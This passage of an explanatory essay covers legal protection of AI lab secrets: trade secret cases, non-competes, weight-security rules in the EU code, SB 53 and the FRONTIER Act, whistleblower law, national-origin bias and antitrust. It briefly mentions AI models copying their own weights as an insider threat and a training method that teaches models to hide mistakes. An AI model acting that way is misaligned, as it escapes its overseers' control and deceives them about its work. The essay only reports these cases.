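| The 30-to-60% range and the 200-step timetable | Probably not | They are valuable and unpublished, so they qualify if the company protected them |
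| How to tell from a graph that a training run is going wrong | Yes | An engineer could learn this in any similar job |
| Four other ranges gave worse results | Unclear | Lawyers disagree about failed experiments |

Priya may not use the secret settings even if she took no files, because a secret she remembers is still a secret. It is less clear whether she may use the results of the failed experiments. According to the official commentary on the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, the model for most state laws, proof that a process doesn't work can be a valuable secret. But Priya can't forget the results, and a strict rule could force her new employer to pay for four experiments that she knows will fail. Courts that followed Pedraza-Fariña's advice would let her use the results.

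California's courts tend to favour the employee. In a case decided in 2020, a start-up called Hooked accused Apple of using its methods for recommending apps. Within weeks of joining Apple, a former Hooked employee had written a detailed plan for a similar system, and an expert considered the two companies' source code similar. According to JD Supra, a legal news service, the court found only that the engineers "drew on knowledge and skills they gained from Hooked", which California allows. A section of the state's Labor Code, quoted in FindLaw's *Trade Secret Developments in California*, gives employers "everything which an employee acquires by virtue of his employment" except pay. Read literally, the section would cover Priya's skill, but the Hooked decision shows that courts don't go that far.

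xAI's failed suit against OpenAI concerned techniques much like Priya's. The law firm Beck Reed Riden explains that the case eventually came down to one claim, that Xuechen Li had disclosed xAI's reinforcement learning and post-training techniques for Grok 4 during a recruiting presentation at OpenAI. Konduparty (2026) reports that Judge Lin found too little to show that OpenAI's staff knew Li had revealed any secrets. This time she dismissed the claims without permission to amend them, according to MLex's *Musk's xAI loses US trade secret case against OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI then asked the court to make xAI pay more than a million dollars of its legal fees.

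Even a company with better evidence would have to trace the secret's influence through a rival's training pipeline, which it can't inspect until a court orders disclosure, as Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* points out. If Priya's new employer used her settings, outsiders would see only a slightly better or cheaper model.

The requirement of reasonable measures gives laboratories a legal reason to restrict access. If a company lets dozens of people read a training recipe in an open chat channel, the recipe is easier to steal and the company will find it harder to convince a judge that it was a secret. Beck Reed Riden's *xAI Files Amended Complaint Against OpenAI* says xAI cited confidentiality agreements in its suit that prohibited staff from keeping or disclosing company material after they left.

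### Why California doesn't stop people from joining rivals

A non-compete would avoid most of these problems of proof, because the employer would only have to show where Priya now works. But section 16600 of California's Business and Professions Code voids nearly all non-competes, with exceptions mainly for people who sell a business. Since January 2024, California has also prohibited employers from trying to enforce a void non-compete that an employee signed in another state. The Federal Trade Commission tried to ban most non-competes nationwide in 2024, but a court in Texas blocked the rule before it took effect, and the commission abandoned its appeal in September 2025.

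California's ban on non-compete agreements doesn't let people compete with an employer while they still work there. In *Techno Lite, Inc. v. Emcod, LLC*, as summarised by Justia, the court held that a promise not to do so is valid. A researcher who secretly builds a rival start-up on evenings and weekends can therefore be liable even without taking any files.

Some employers have tried to get the effect of a non-compete without a contract. Under the doctrine of inevitable disclosure, a court can keep an employee from taking a similar job at a direct competitor if the employee would inevitably use the old employer's secrets there. In the best-known case, from 1995, a PepsiCo manager named William Redmond, who knew the company's plans for sports drinks, left for Quaker, which made Gatorade. The court kept him out of his new job for several months, although PepsiCo had not shown that he had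 taken anything.

The argument is easy to apply to AI. If Priya has to choose training problems at her new job, she can hardly ignore what she knows about which range works. But the same is true of almost every senior researcher who joins a rival, so courts that accepted the argument could stop most moves between leading laboratories.

California rejected the inevitable disclosure doctrine in 2002, in a case about a sales executive who left the lock manufacturer Schlage for a competitor. WilmerHale's *Narrowing of Trade Secret Protection under California Law* recounts that the executive had attended key meetings at Schlage after accepting the new job and before telling anyone he was leaving. The court still found no evidence that he had misused secrets. It reasoned that the doctrine would give Schlage an after-the-fact non-compete that he had never agreed to.

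The federal act has a similar limit. Any conditions a judge places on someone's new job must be based on evidence that the person threatens to misuse a secret, and not "merely on the information the person knows". Copied files can provide such evidence, which helps explain why a judge could temporarily bar Li from working on generative AI at OpenAI. A researcher who takes only what they remember is much harder to restrain, even if that knowledge is worth more than the files.

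### Notice and garden leave in Britain

British employers can delay an employee's move to another employer by requiring several months' notice. They often put the employee on garden leave during that time, which means the employee is paid but does no work and can't start another job. British courts also enforce non-competes that apply after the job ends, if they protect a legitimate business interest and go no further than reasonably necessary. In November 2025 the government began consulting on whether to limit or ban non-competes.

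Business Insider reported in April 2025, citing former employees, that Google DeepMind used non-competes of six months for some of its AI staff in Britain and up to a year for some senior researchers. California bans non-competes, so Google can't impose the same restriction on their colleagues there.

Six months of garden leave is long enough for many secrets to lose their value, since a new technique may give a lead of only a few months. For a researcher on £300,000 a year, it costs the employer £150,000, which may be cheap if the secret is worth millions. But six months or a year away from a fast-moving field is a serious loss for the researcher, and the field loses their work as well. Researchers on garden leave can also still talk to friends at their next employer, so only their duty of confidentiality and their own discretion protect the secret.

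### Duties to guard against insiders

Lawmakers have started to require AI companies to protect model weights, and some of these rules mention insiders. The table compares the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (European Commission, *Safety & Security Chapter*), California's SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) and a federal bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

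| | Wording | What it means for staff | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | Protection of weights from "insider threats", including "periodic personnel integrity testing" | Background checks, training and limits on access | Voluntary; final since July 10, 2025 |
| SB 53 | Protection from "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties" | The company chooses the measures | In force since January 1, 2026 |
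| FRONTIER Act | "Cybersecurity to secure nonpublic model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer" | Its list of framework requirements doesn't mention vetting | Introduced in the House in July 2026 |

The EU code is the most specific. Companies that sign it agree to check the background of employees and contractors who have, or might reasonably obtain, access to unreleased weights or the systems that control them. They also agree to train staff to recognise and report insider threats, which the code defines to include senior managers, disgruntled employees, infiltrated spies, AI models that copy their own weights, and accidental leaks of a model. A company can replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective. The code mentions "integrity testing" but doesn't define it, so it could mean sending staff fake bribes or merely checking whether they report a suspicious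 request.

Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* (2025) describes the code as a voluntary way to show compliance with the AI Act. The Act is binding and requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. The Commission's power to fine companies that violate their duties under the Act was due to begin on August 2, 2026.

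The code protects weights better than ideas, and it exposes some ideas to more people. Before a company releases a model in Europe, it gives the EU's AI Office a report, unredacted except where national security law requires otherwise. The report describes the techniques the company plans to use to develop the model over the next six months, and may summarise new architectures that make training much more efficient. EU law obliges officials to keep the report confidential, but sharing it with them increases the number of people who could leak it.

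SB 53 applies mainly to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework describing how they protect unreleased weights, and they must follow it. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation. But the law sets no minimum standard, so a company could comply by promising only modest precautions against insiders and then taking them.

SB 53 may also cover fewer models than lawmakers expected. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and according to Jared Kaplan, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer. The duty to protect weights might therefore not apply to some leading models. California's Department of Technology has to recommend by January 1, 2027 whether to update the definition.

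SB 53 requires companies to report a theft of weights only if it results in death or injury. If an engineer sold a complete model to a foreign government, the company would not have to report it until someone was hurt or killed. The FRONTIER Act would require companies to report any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, within 72 hours according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary on the bill.

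The bill's prospects are uncertain. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed it on July 23 (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). A month later, another congressman was pressing for a committee to take it up in September (Kelley, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, 2026). House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

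Two other federal proposals from 2026 concern laboratory security less directly. Senator Mark Warner's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) aims to improve tracking of AI security and safety incidents. Cybersecurity Dive reports that a June discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, would have government auditors examine the measures that protect model weights.

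### When staff have a right to disclose

An employee who reports a danger may have to reveal a secret to explain it. The Defend Trade Secrets Act therefore gives immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, if they do so solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Employers must mention this immunity in confidentiality agreements. An employer that doesn't can't recover extra damages or legal fees if it sues the employee over a trade secret.

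The immunity doesn't cover disclosure to a journalist or a researcher at another laboratory, and it is of little help if a dangerous practice breaks no law. SB 53 partly fills this gap by prohibiting companies from punishing certain employees who report a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. The risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Employees can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a manager, and large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel with monthly updates on the investigation.

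However, this protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. If Priya noticed that her training method taught models to hide mistakes, she might not qualify, because her job is to make models more capable. California's general whistleblower law would still protect her if she reported a violation of law. If compartmentalisation keeps safety staff from seeing how a method works, its problems may be visible only to employees like Priya, who may lack the more specific protection.

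The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would cover more people. It would prohibit retaliation against staff who report AI dangers, or security lapses that could let someone steal AI technology, and employers could not make staff sign these rights away. It would protect an engineer who warned officials that a laboratory was careless about insider threats. Congress had evidently not finished legislating on whistleblower protections by September 2026, when a coalition letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) listed them among measures that "deserve Congress's attention".

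OpenAI's former exit agreements show how confidentiality can conflict with such rights. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company and to keep the promise itself secret. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly, refused to sign, although he said the shares made up most of his family's wealth. Sam Altman said he was embarrassed by the provision and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares. The company then released most former employees from the promise.

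The promise covered much more than secrets, so someone could break it by saying that OpenAI spent too little on safety, without revealing any technical detail. Because the company could threaten people's shares, it also didn't need to persuade a judge that a statement was harmful. In July 2024, whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's agreements had also required staff to get permission before giving information to federal regulators and to waive whistleblower rewards. The commission's rules prohibit agreements that obstruct reports to it. OpenAI replied that its policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures.

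SB 53 would now stop a company from enforcing such an agreement against a covered employee who went to the Attorney General. Its whistleblower section doesn't protect public criticism, so a researcher who wants to warn the public or staff at other laboratories still depends mainly on the wording of the contract.

Security warnings can become controversial inside a company. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI dismissed in 2024, told Dwarkesh Patel that he had written a memo warning of inadequate protection against foreign spies. He said human resources had told him it was racist to worry about espionage by the Chinese Communist Party. OpenAI said his security concerns had not led to his dismissal.

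### Suspicion based on national origin

The Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids most employers to discriminate by race or national origin. A laboratory can ask everyone with access to a secret about foreign contacts, but it can't investigate only its Chinese-born engineers. The act has an exception for jobs that require a government security clearance. A separate immigration law protects citizens, refugees and many permanent residents from discrimination by citizenship, unless another law or a government contract requires such discrimination. A company that adopted RAND's fifth security level without government backing could break the law, because at that level a laboratory would not routinely share some insights with foreign nationals.

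Export controls can limit which staff may see controlled technology, because showing it to some foreign nationals inside the United States counts as exporting it to their country. Companies that apply these controls too broadly can face discrimination claims. In 2023 General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 after the Justice Department concluded that its export checks had discriminated against non-citizens.

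The US Justice Department focused on one country in its China Initiative, which ran from November 2018 to February 2022 and aimed to counter economic espionage and theft of research. The department argued that the threat was real and unusually large, and said that about 80% of its economic espionage prosecutions alleged conduct that would benefit the Chinese state. In 2021 a jury convicted Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer who had cultivated employees of American aviation companies, of plotting to steal jet-engine technology. Such cases are good evidence that Chinese intelligence recruits insiders. The 80% figure is weaker evidence of China's share of all theft, because it counts only prosecutions.

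Many of the China Initiative's cases involved no spying. In December 2021 MIT Technology Review found that only about a quarter of the 77 cases in its database included charges under the Economic Espionage Act. In others, prosecutors accused academics of hiding links to Chinese institutions, for example on grant applications. Nearly 90% of the defendants were of Chinese heritage. In January 2022 prosecutors dropped all charges against Gang Chen, an engineering professor at MIT, a year after his arrest.

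When the department ended the initiative, Assistant Attorney General Matthew Olsen said he had seen no sign that prejudice had influenced its decisions. But he acknowledged that grouping the cases under one country's name had helped create a harmful perception of bias. He promised to keep countering Chinese espionage under a broader strategy.

To study the effect on scientists, Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 academics of Chinese descent at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022 for *Caught in the crossfire* (2023). Of these, 72% did not feel safe as researchers and 61% had thought about leaving the country. Among those who had received federal grants, 45% said they now avoided applying for them. Publication records also showed more scientists moving back to China. The survey may overstate the fear, since worried people had more reason to answer, and it had no baseline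 from before 2018. Pandemic-era hostility and better jobs in China could also explain some of the departures.

AI laboratories would lose a lot if such fears spread. The think tank MacroPolo estimated that 38% of leading AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 took their first degree in China, slightly more than the 37% who took it in the United States. Suspecting people because of their origin would also be a poor way to find spies. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees from one country, two of them spies, and 4,000 others, one of them a spy. Each person in the smaller group is eight times as likely to be a spy, yet 998 of them are innocent, and a company that watched only that group would miss the third spy. Honest employees would also be less willing to report an approach by a foreign intelligence service if they expected to become suspects by reporting it.

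### Agreements between competitors

American antitrust law forbids rival laboratories from agreeing not to recruit each other's staff, even though such agreements could reduce leaks that occur when employees change jobs. In 2010 the Justice Department sued Apple, Google, Intel and three other companies over agreements not to approach each other's employees. The companies settled without admitting wrongdoing. Apple, Google, Intel and Adobe later agreed to pay $415 million to settle a suit by about 64,000 workers, or about $6,500 a worker before legal fees. The Justice Department has since warned that it may treat such agreements as crimes. A company can still decide on its own not to recruit from a rival, and a narrow agreement may be lawful if it is part of a genuine joint project.

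A shared list of suspected leakers would carry a similar risk. If five laboratories agreed not to hire anyone on the list, a researcher wrongly accused by one laboratory could lose access to most of the field.

Courts judge exchanges of information largely by their probable effect on competition. If engineers at rival companies discuss why a training run keeps crashing, both companies may improve their products, but if their managers exchange salary plans, future prices or release dates, the companies may find it easier to stop competing. Trading know-how therefore tends to create more trouble under trade secret law than under antitrust law. Companies have had more freedom to share warnings about hackers because the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act protects such exchanges from antitrust claims. In February 2026 Congress extended that act only until the end of September, and Cybersecurity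 Dive reports that the Great American AI Act would renew it.

Safety talks between competitors are harder to classify under antitrust law, because the safest decision may be to release a model later. On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, the Associated Press reported. Dario Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Sam Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

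The subscribers have to show an agreement. The Supreme Court held in 2007 that companies don't violate the law merely by acting in parallel, even if each knows what the others are doing. American law also protects competitors who jointly ask the government for regulation, which should cover an appeal for a legally enforced slowdown but doesn't cover a private deal to delay models.

If the companies did make such a deal, a good motive might not make it legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that it could forbid competitive bidding because low prices would lead to unsafe buildings. Laboratories could reply that a brief delay to fix a dangerous flaw improves the product, whereas the engineers had only suppressed competition on price. In November, most antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption for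 AI companies but welcomed guidance from regulators. Without that guidance, cautious company lawyers may discourage researchers from warning a rival about a hazard, even when the warning would be legal.
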